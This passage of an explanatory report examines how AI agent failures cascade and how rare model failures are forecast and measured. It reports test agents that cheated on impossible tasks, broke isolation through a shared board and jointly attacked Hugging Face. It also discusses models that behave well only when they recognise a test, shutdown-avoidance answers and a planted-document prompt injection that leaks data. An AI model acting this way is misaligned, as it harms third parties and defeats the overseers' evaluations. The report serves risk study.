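Hallucination therefore shrank along the chain, but so did accuracy. Tracking individual claims from one agent to the next helps explain why. Of the tracked claims, 35.2% were errors that the later agent corrected, 19.4% were errors that it weakened, 21.3% were errors that survived unchanged, and 7.3% were errors that grew worse. Later agents also deleted 11.4% of claims, so some of the improvement in the score came from saying less. In 3.8% of cases, they distorted or removed a claim that had been correct.

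The fall in hallucination could simply mean that LLaMA-3-70B scores better than GPT-5.3. The average score for GPT-5.3 exactly equals the average for first agents, and LLaMA's exactly equals the average for third agents, so the main chains must always have started with GPT-5.3 and, if they had three agents, ended with LLaMA.

A further test used all six orders of the three models. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first in the main chains and 0.33 to 0.34 when it wrote last. Because the model was the same in both positions, reading earlier drafts probably helped. But the benefit depended on which model wrote last. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.26 to 0.27, while Jamshidi and colleagues report that when LLaMA wrote first and DeepSeek-V3 last, the later rewriting increased hallucination.

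The topics also made errors fairly easy to correct, because all three models had probably learned about photosynthesis in training. By contrast, a purchasing agent that receives a stock count of zero cannot check it from general knowledge. Barrak's pipeline, where later agents fixed few earlier errors, may be closer to this case. A firm should therefore not assume that adding agents to a chain will remove errors, unless the later agents can consult an independent source such as the warehouse's own records.

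### Cascades in large teams

Average results from chains of two or three agents are poor evidence about the largest cascades. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded about 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. Each cascade started with one agent's claim and included all later steps in which agents delegated, revised, contradicted or merged work that built on it. Most cascades were small, but the largest had 1,320 steps.

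To test for a heavy tail, the researchers first chose a minimum size, eight steps, above which to fit a curve. They picked the value that gave the smallest maximum gap between the observed and fitted distributions. Then they fitted several shapes by maximum likelihood, which finds the settings that make the observed data most probable, and compared the fits with likelihood-ratio tests. The best fit was a truncated power law:

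P(X = x) ∝ x^(−α) × e^(−x/c).

Here X is the size of a cascade, α was about 2.22 and c is a cutoff. Well below the cutoff, the tail resembles a Pareto distribution with a = α − 1 ≈ 1.22. Far above it, the exponential term makes the probability of larger cascades fall quickly.

The truncated power law fitted better than a log-normal distribution (p = 0.001) and better than a power law without a cutoff (p = 0.012). These results support a heavy tail across a middle range of sizes but a thin one at the far end. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the cutoff to limits on how much text agents can handle, how much they can communicate and how deeply they can divide a task. A system with looser limits might have a higher cutoff, so its operator could not safely extrapolate from these experiments.

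The size of the largest cascade grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power 0.85. By that rule, the largest cascade in a team of 512 agents would be about 34 times as big as in a team of 8. But the researchers also gave larger teams more work, so the number of agents may not explain all of the growth.

Some of the detailed figures are suspicious. The paper estimates α separately for 16 combinations of task and step type, in teams with four communication structures. In all 16 cases, the estimate for a star-shaped team is exactly 0.16 below the one for a chain, the estimate for a hierarchy is exactly 0.10 below it, and the estimate for a mesh is exactly 0.30 below it. Separate fits to noisy data would almost never produce this pattern. Several estimates also fall outside the range of 2 to 3 that the paper reports. Until someone explains this, the comparison between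 team structures deserves little weight, and the overall fit needs to be replicated.

A large cascade of work may also reflect a hard task that needs many steps, rather than a cascade of failures. Still, 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed. In a median cascade, 19% of steps merged different agents' work, compared with 8% in the largest 1% of cascades. Venkatesh and Cui then made agents merge their work whenever too many unresolved branches had built up. This raised the success rate by about 2% to 12% in relative terms, depending on the task and team structure, so unresolved disagreement probably caused some of the failures.

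### The social multiplier

A firm also needs to know how much extra harm imitation could cause across its fleet. Nagaraj and Lee derive a simple formula in their Theorem 2.16. Suppose each agent would cause an average harm of u on its own, and then adds a share k of its peers' average harm. If H is the average harm per agent in the whole fleet, then

H = u + kH, so H = u/(1 − k).

Suppose each of many purchasing agents would order $1,000 too much on its own, but also adds 80% of the average excess it sees in the others' orders (k = 0.8). The average excess rises from $1,000 to $1,800, then $2,440, and eventually approaches $5,000, five times what it would be without imitation. Imitation would double the excess at k = 0.5 and multiply it by ten at k = 0.9.

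This multiplier has the same form as the total size of a cascade, 1/(1 − R), and is just as sensitive to small errors when k is near 1. It applies only if harm can keep growing, so it would not apply to 100 deployments that can each fail only once and do a fixed amount of harm.

Imitation at a constant rate does not create a tail risk where none existed. In a large fleet with only independent failures, random differences between agents average out before imitation multiplies the losses, so the total is larger but still predictable. If the fleet also faces a shared shock, imitation multiplies the expected loss and the expected shortfall by the same factor.

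The result changes if agents defer to each other more under stress. Suppose each agent runs on a different model and causes $100,000 of harm a year on its own. In ordinary years k is 0.2, so the average harm per agent is $125,000. Once a century, a crisis raises k to 0.8 without doing any direct damage, and the average rises to $500,000. The expected annual loss is about $129,000 per agent, but the 99% expected shortfall is $500,000 per agent, regardless of fleet size.

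Nagaraj and Lee show that a firm could reduce this risk by dividing the fleet into groups whose members respond only to each other, as long as the groups come under stress at different times. That condition would not hold in a market-wide crisis. Nagaraj and Lee call the idea that deference rises under stress a conjecture, because no experiment has tested it.

Agents can influence each other through persuasion as well as imitation. Suppose a compromised agent directly causes an average of 0.8 failures through technical links, such as shared passwords, and another 0.4 by persuading other agents to act. The branching ratio is then 1.2, which is high enough for a major outbreak, although neither route could sustain one alone. A security team that measured only the technical links would wrongly conclude that the fleet was safe. This calculation assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the problem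 by both routes. If it can only persuade others, a major outbreak requires at least one route to exceed 1 alone.

There is some evidence that presentation can sway agents. Hansen and Lee also marked good news in red and bad news in green, reversing the usual convention. About a quarter of the agents' decisions became outright errors, even though the instructions still stated the correct probabilities.

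### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but the first message appeared on a shared message board that evening, and within hours more than 50 agents were using it. About 1,200 had used it by 13 July. On 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined an attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 took part overall. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

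Much of this behaviour had a shared cause. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal OpenAI model, and an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks often started looking for ways to cheat before they had contact with other agents. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so the behaviour did not spread from a single accident. If each agent had cheated alone for these reasons, the incidents would have been compounding failures.

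But the model and the tasks alone cannot explain everything. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, at least 6,000 agents had impossible tasks, and at most a fifth of those agents reached the board. Direct evidence of spread comes from 11 July, when hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack after one agent reproduced another's finding and posted the result. Most of them would probably not have switched at that point without the post, so this part was a cascade by the counterfactual test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent whose reasoning combined the two causes: "task impossible, peers doing it".

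The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the board, and many of those had been looking for a way to cheat. It is therefore not a general estimate of how easily agents influence each other. The counts are also approximate, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and found that these agents made errors.

Nobody can measure the share due to spread, because the incident had no comparison group like the independent world in the music experiment. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a fleet's total losses look much the same whether they come from a hidden shared cause, from contagion or from agents responding to each other. To tell these apart, someone has to vary which agents can communicate. The wholesaler could run two copies of its fleet in a test system, give both the same faulty update and block messages between agents in one copy. If it repeated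 the test enough times to rule out chance, any extra failures in the connected copy would come from spread.

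## How can the worst failures of one AI system be estimated in advance?

The wholesaler can inject faults into a test system to see how they spread, but the worst failures of a single AI system may never appear in a test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model whose safeguards will probably fail on one prompt in a hundred million. A developer who tests a million random prompts has about a 1% chance of including one of these. If customers then send ten billion prompts, they will send about a hundred of them. Even if the model passes all million tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of three in a million, which is 300 times the rate at which these prompts occur.

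Developers learn more from a test if they record how close the model came to failing, as well as whether it failed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

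### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to forecast failures. The developer first draws test inputs from the same source as real use and estimates, for each input, the probability p that it causes the unwanted behaviour. For the wholesaler's purchasing agent, an input could be a supplier's offer, and p the share of repeated runs in which the agent signs a ruinous contract. These probabilities can differ by many powers of ten, so the developer converts each one into a score:

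score = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p. It is about −3.1 when p is one in ten billion, −1.5 when p is 1% and 2.3 when p is 90%.

Next, the developer ranks the scores. In a test of 1,000 inputs, about one input in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top score, two in 1,000 score at least as high as the second, and so on. The developer plots the ten highest scores against the logarithms of these frequencies, fits a straight line and extends it to the size of the deployment. Reversing the formula turns the forecast score back into a probability.

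Suppose the line shows that scores become ten times rarer with each extra point, and that one input in 1,000 reaches a score of −3. A one-in-a-billion input is a million times rarer, or six factors of ten, so the line predicts a score of −3 + 6 = 3.

| How rare the input is | Score | Chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −3 | about 1 in 530 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
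| 1 in 100,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 | 95% |

A developer who tried each of 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly see no failures and might conclude that the model was safe. If the line holds, a deployment a thousand times larger will contain an input that causes a failure on more than a third of tries.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, each one-point increase in score in the tail is rarer by a constant factor, which gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues expect the scores to be of this type by analogy with how language models improve during training. The analogy doesn't prove this, so the case for the method rests mainly on how well it has worked.

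The line can also be used to forecast the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which can be high even if no single input is likely to cause one. If a million inputs each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a language model to write 100,000 requests about each substance. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer, to save computing time.

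The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time. In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

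In the wider tests, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Measured in percentage points, the average error was less than two, so many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities. A developer should still treat any single forecast as very rough.

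The line had a larger advantage in forecasting how often inputs would exceed a danger threshold when this happened too rarely to measure in the test. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of about 6, compared with about 4,500 for the bell curve. The gap is so large because a moderate error in the height of the tail becomes a huge error in how often inputs reach a given height.

In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

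The method also worked for forecasting some misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to avoid being shut down. When no tested instruction had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the method's forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for forecasts based on the bell curve. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does as an agent.

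None of these experiments extended the line by more than three powers of ten, and going from a thousand inputs to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale because it needs only a somewhat longer line, but checking this directly would require billions of test inputs. Angell and colleagues also made successful forecasts from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded questions to the other 70%. That increase of only 2.3 times provides little evidence about long extrapolations.

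### Bent tails and missing inputs

The forecast depends on two assumptions. One is that the tail stays straight, but the line in the table above could bend just beyond the test scores. If each further point were five times rarer instead of ten, the one-in-a-million input would cause a failure 76% of the time instead of 37%. If each were a hundred times rarer, it would cause one about 1% of the time. The ten scores used to draw the line would be the same in all three cases, so the developer would have no warning.

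The other assumption is that the test set is representative, meaning it includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Suppose one input in 20,000 uses a trick that gives it a score of 2, or an 87% chance of causing a failure. A test of 1,000 inputs has about a 5% chance of including the trick, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain it about five times. The line in the table would put the worst failure probability in that deployment at only 6.6%. If the scores of common inputs contain little information about the scores of rare ones, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can solve this problem.

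Even rewording a question can produce a kind of input that the tests didn't include. Angell and colleagues used a language model to reword harmful questions without trying to make them more effective. For one question, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about five times in a trillion to the original wording, and 0.15% of the time to the worst of 25 rewordings.

Real use can also change after the test, especially if attackers adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of inputs can look almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

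### Forecasts that were too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They used eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

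These factors overstate the usual error because they come from the worst deployment size for each model. A sample of 44 prompts is also smaller than those Jones and colleagues used, and they found that larger samples improved the forecasts. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast the highest of 50,000 scores. They tried five kinds of score, including the length of the reply and a toxicity rating, and the average forecast was too high for four of them. They suspect that some of these kinds of score have a ceiling and that the line runs past it. A developer therefore cannot correct the forecasts by always raising them.

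To explain why the direction varies, Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into parts. Leaving out a remainder that is small for some tails but not others,

forecast score − highest real score ≈ noise + curvature − missing inputs.

The noise comes from luck in the test. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but there is an 18% chance that it is rarer than one in 5,000. On average, the top scores are rarer than the method assumes, and the gap is largest for the highest score. This makes the line too steep on average, and forecasts tend to be too high when the line uses only ten scores. Placing the scores differently on the plot can remove this bias, but not the random variation. Apart from its scale, the noise follows the same distribution for every model.

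Curvature makes the forecast too high if real scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster. Missing inputs can only make it too low. Both sources of error depend on the model as well as the inputs, so a developer could reduce them by changing the model.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model until the line predicts its worst failures accurately. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its predictions are from the highest scores in the simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

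Training could reduce the error by making the model more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. Risk can still rise, because changing the model for one input also changes it for others, so the researchers also measured the risk after training.

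The researchers tried the method in two small settings. In a password game, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had instructions to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks the researchers had optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. In a gridworld, a simple simulated environment, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts had many traps.

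| Method | Reduction in squared error, password game | Reduction in squared error, gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictable failures | about 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Training only to reduce risk or raise reward | under 6-fold | 15-fold |
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | under 6-fold | 6-fold |
| Training for predictable failures, then correcting the forecast | about 75-fold | 52-fold |
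| Training only to reduce risk or raise reward, then correcting the forecast | under 6-fold | 26-fold |

In the password game, the typical forecast's error fell from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of about two. In the gridworld, the new training was no better than ordinary training until the researchers also corrected the forecasts using errors from the training layouts.

These results show that training can change the shape of a model's tail and that the improvement carries over to new passwords and layouts. But the training data contained the same kinds of rare attack and trap as the final test, so the experiments don't show that the method would help with a kind of input nobody had thought of. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and in the language experiments a failure was a single word or part of a word.

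The practical value of the 60-fold improvement is also uncertain. Both the new training and ordinary safety training lowered the highest probability of leaking the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. If those figures are right, a leak is so unlikely that a 50-fold error in the forecast hardly matters. The researchers also sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model to check whether training had only moved the leaks to later in the reply. The original model leaked the password 388 times, and neither trained version leaked it.

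The first attempts on toxic prompts from real users improved the forecasts, but the models that the researchers checked no longer gave usable replies to ordinary prompts and mostly produced asterisks. A gentler version of the training, which limited how far the model could change, reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This smaller improvement is probably a better guide to what a developer could expect from a working product.

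The training also requires scoring the risk of large sets of inputs, which forecasting is supposed to avoid. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful to developers who need many forecasts from small test sets.

### Provoking failures and reweighting them

Another approach is to make a rare failure common in the test and then correct for this in the estimate. Suppose one real prompt in a hundred million uses a certain attack, and a tester puts the attack in one test prompt out of ten. The attack is then ten million times as common as in real use, so each failure it causes should count as one ten-millionth of a failure. If 1,000 test prompts produce 50 such failures, the estimated failure rate is

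50 × 0.0000001 / 1,000 = 5 in a billion.

Importance sampling draws inputs likely to cause a rare failure more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested it on small language models by estimating how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular rare token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of input, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal signals and extend its tail, and then by ordinary random sampling.

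Importance sampling doesn't work if the tester can't find any input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it from the output. A search for an input that produces one chosen output would find nothing, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

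*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs. One of the methods based on internal signals tended to overestimate. It did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, while the paper's new method usually did best when the scoring penalised both kinds of error about equally. A developer more worried about missing a catastrophe than about false alarms might therefore prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

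Testers can also apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal signals to make a version that refused less often. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and gave less weight to harmful answers that the original model was less likely to produce. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues' line requires such an estimate for each input, so testers can combine the two methods. But the tester needs access to the model's parameters, which a customer such as the wholesaler usually lacks.

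*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages, using only prompts and replies. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and so on, one prompt in a million passes the sixth. The researchers used as few as 200 runs to estimate the chance of extremely long replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they generated the prompts by an artificial random process, and they warn that the results do not estimate failure rates in real use.

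Importance sampling works better when testers can find inputs that cause failures and know how common those inputs are in real use. It doesn't require a straight tail, and it can include kinds of input too rare to appear in a random test. But nobody knows exactly how often customers will type a particular attack. Red teams, which search for failures, can show that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. Fitting the line requires only a representative sample of inputs.

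Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. A harmful answer from a chat model can stay in a researcher's file, but an agent may be able to act on other systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Forecasting from near misses is safer for failures that could spread beyond the test, although its estimates may be less accurate.

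### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only then. Such a model would have low risk scores in the test, and a line fitted to them would forecast low risk in deployment. Importance sampling corrects for unusual inputs, but not for a model that behaves differently because it has recognised the test.

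Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might receive in deployment. The tester would then not need to know which inputs the model would recognise as real. But if the tester relied on finding a failing input and found none, the estimate would still be zero.

Developers can also make tests harder for a model to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

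The researchers' forecasts of how often the new models would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. In the largest error for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as imperfect imitations of the tools the model used. Such differences could be a serious problem when forecasting the behaviour of an agent that places orders and makes payments.

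Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred at least about once in 33,000 replies. The prompt that occurs once in a hundred million is about 3,000 times rarer, and Williams and colleagues still recommend traditional stress tests for tail risks. A developer could use the replayed conversations as the test set for Jones and colleagues' line, which would make the test more representative and harder for the model to recognise as a test. The test set would still omit any kind of input that customers had not yet sent.

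## How can the risk of many AI systems together be measured?

A forecast of one model's worst failures covers only part of a firm's risk. The total also depends on how often several systems fail together and how far a failure in one spreads to others. Researchers have proposed estimating the total risk by simulating a workflow, having experts trace the routes to harm, comparing what a fleet of AI systems could do with what its controls could stop, and inferring the risk from market data. All four rely on assumptions for the most important numbers.

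### Simulating a workflow

Perrier splits a workflow into stages, gives each stage a distribution of costs or delays, and links the stages. Monte Carlo simulation then produces a loss distribution for the whole workflow, which the analyst uses to calculate value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). The analyst runs the simulation with no AI, with AI in one stage and with AI in every stage, and attributes the differences in loss to AI.

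Perrier's example is a hypothetical warehouse that forecasts demand, picks goods from the shelves and delivers them. At each stage, AI usually does better than the old process, but its result occasionally comes from a separate distribution meant to represent disasters. This happens about 2% of the time in forecasting and picking.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI, usually | With AI, occasionally |
|---|---|---|---|
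| Forecast error | Mean 0, standard deviation 15 | Mean 0, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal, mean 3.7 |
| Picking time | Mean 10 | Mean 8 | Pareto |
| Delivery time | Mean 3.1 | Mean 2.4 | Weibull |

Perrier links the stages with a Gaussian copula in one version and a Markov chain in the other. In a Markov chain, the process moves between a few states, such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

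A Markov chain can represent a cascade because it models how a failure at one step changes the chance of failure at the next. Suppose 5% of forecasts are bad, and picking fails badly 1% of the time after a good forecast and 10% of the time after a bad one. Picking then fails badly 1.45% of the time overall (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%), and about a third of those failures follow a bad forecast. A copula, like a correlation, could reproduce how often bad forecasts and picking failures occur together, but not which one affects the other.

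The results depend heavily on which version the analyst uses.

| | Copula: mean | Copula: 95% VaR | Copula: 95% ES | Markov: mean | Markov: 95% VaR | Markov: 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Partial AI | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Full AI | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

Full AI raises ES in both versions, by 25% with the copula and 62% with the Markov chain. But it lowers VaR by 29% with the copula and raises it by 82% with the Markov chain, so a manager who judged by VaR would decide whether to adopt AI based on which version they saw. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average outcome, which is true only of the copula version. The two versions also use different inputs, so comparing them does not establish which way of linking stages is better.

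The inputs explain most of the copula results. The total adds a percentage forecast error to two lengths of time, so a negative error offsets a delay. The published mean without AI, 13.0, matches this sum (0 + 10 + 3.1). If the stages were independent, forecast errors would account for about 90% of the total's variance. The fall in VaR therefore comes mainly from the assumption that AI cuts the standard deviation of those errors from 15 to 10.

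The rise in ES comes from the assumed disasters. Without them, and with independent stages, the 95% ES for full AI would be about 32 instead of 63. One of the disasters, the occasional forecasting failure, is also too mild. It averages 3.7, while the average error of an ordinary AI forecast is about 8. The example is a useful template for the calculation, but it provides no evidence about whether AI makes warehouses riskier.

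### Lookalike distributions

Analysts could replace some of these assumptions with the lookalike distributions described earlier, Perrier's term for distributions borrowed from similar technologies. They can also start by assuming that the AI system behaves exactly like the process it replaces. As results come in, they re-estimate the distribution and run a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the assumed shape still matches the data. If it doesn't, they choose a heavier-tailed shape.

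AI may resemble the older technology in ordinary use but differ from it in the worst cases, and the goodness-of-fit test is weak protection against this. One of the tests Perrier suggests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the observed and assumed cumulative probabilities. If an analyst leaves out a kind of disaster that happens 2% of the time, that gap is at most about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 observations, the standard test rejects the assumed shape only if the gap exceeds about 4.3 points. Lowering that threshold to 2 points would take about 4,600 observations. Perrier's other suggestion, the Anderson–Darling test, gives more weight to the tails, but no test can detect a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

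A lookalike also describes only one stage or one machine. Mechanical pickers wear out at different times, whereas a thousand AI pickers running on the same model could all fail at once after an update. The mechanical pickers' records would not show this risk, so the analyst has to add the shared cause separately, for example with a beta-factor model.

Still, a firm that has to decide now cannot wait for ten years of AI records. The wholesaler could run its simulation with several lookalikes, some with much heavier tails than others. If they all lead to the same decision, the choice of lookalike matters little.

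### Tracing routes to harm

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have long used probabilistic risk assessment to study accidents that have rarely or never happened. At a nuclear plant, for example, they list the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* turns this method into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems, with a spreadsheet to guide the assessors.

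Assessors begin with a list of hazards under four headings: what the system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could harm. They take one item at a time, suppose it is as strong as it could plausibly become with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm would be possible. They consider harms from incompetence, such as a wrong diagnosis, and harms from competence, such as a system succeeding at something nobody wanted. Harms from competence are harder to find because ordinary tests measure whether a system does its job well.

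For each serious hazard, assessors write out the steps that lead from the system to the harm. They can work forwards from a capability or backwards from a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions where an AI system will read it. The system stores the document, retrieves it during a routine query and sends confidential data to an outsider.

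Assessors then score each route for severity and likelihood. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Likelihood also comes in broad bands, because exact probabilities would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions for every route. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate.

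Splitting a route into steps makes each judgment easier, but the uncertainties multiply. Suppose the wholesaler's assessors think there is a 10% chance each year that someone plants a false supplier document, a 10% chance that the purchasing agent acts on it, and a 10% chance that a checking agent approves the order. The chance of a bad order is then 0.1% a year. If each estimate could be from 3% to 30%, the result could range from 0.0027% to 2.7%, a thousandfold difference.

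The steps may also depend on each other. If the checking agent runs on the same model as the purchasing agent and approves 60% of the documents that fooled the purchasing agent, the chance of a bad order is 0.6%, six times the first estimate. Analysts therefore have to estimate each step's chance of failure given that the earlier steps have already failed.

The procedure accounts for interactions between risks in three ways. Assessors can fill in a grid that pairs the system's features and ask whether any pair creates a danger that neither feature creates alone. For example, knowledge of cybersecurity becomes more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network. Assessors can also work through a list of mechanisms that spread or enlarge harm. In a medical example, a biased diagnostic system causes small harms that accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar models and so make the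 same errors, and doctors gradually adapt their practice to the system. For groups of related routes, assessors can build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

All three are optional. The quicker versions of the assessment leave out interactions and the spread of harm, so a firm short of time could produce a report that looks complete but treats every risk separately. The fuller versions examine pairs of features systematically but rely on assessors to think of dangerous combinations of three or more.

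The final report contains a card with overall risk levels, a grid that counts scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning. It doesn't contain a loss distribution, so the wholesaler could not use it to set a reserve. The procedure also assesses one AI system at a time, so a firm with 100 agents would have to treat the whole fleet as one system or produce 100 reports. The procedure's main advantage is breadth, because a team that works through the whole list may find a route that nobody would have put into a simulation.

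### Exposure against containment

Nagaraj and Lee start with the fleet as a whole. Their first measure, the containment-mismatch index, adapts a measure of whether a bank could raise cash as fast as its creditors could withdraw it. For each agent and each type of harm, the firm estimates the agent's reach, which is the harm it could do if it used all its permissions, and its containment, which is the harm that controls could prevent or reverse in time. Conditions affect both, so

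mismatch = e × reach − c × containment,

where e is the share of the reach that becomes active and c is the share of the containment that works. A positive result means that the agent could do more harm than the controls could handle.

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent could place $5 million of orders in a day, and staff could cancel $2 million of them in time. On an ordinary day, the agent uses 10% of its authority and the staff are fully available:

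0.1 × $5 million − 1.0 × $2 million = −$1.5 million.

On a crisis day, a supplier's collapse makes the agent use 80% of its authority, while the staff are so busy that they can cancel only 40% of their usual amount:

0.8 × $5 million − 0.4 × $2 million = $3.2 million.

If 3% of days are crises, the average mismatch is −$1.4 million, which looks safe, but the 95% ES is about $1.3 million because crises make up three-fifths of the worst 5% of days. A firm that measured its controls only on quiet days would not notice this risk.

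The index keeps different types of harm separate, so money saved cannot cancel out a privacy breach. It also leaves out irreversible harm, such as the deletion of the only copy of a database, for which the firm sets a maximum acceptable probability. As with a single agent, detection cannot keep the risk below that limit. The firm can prevent the action, and it can also reduce the number of agents exposed to the same cause.

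The crisis conditions, which can affect every agent at once, account for compounding failures but not cascades. The firm therefore has to estimate the branching ratio, R, separately.

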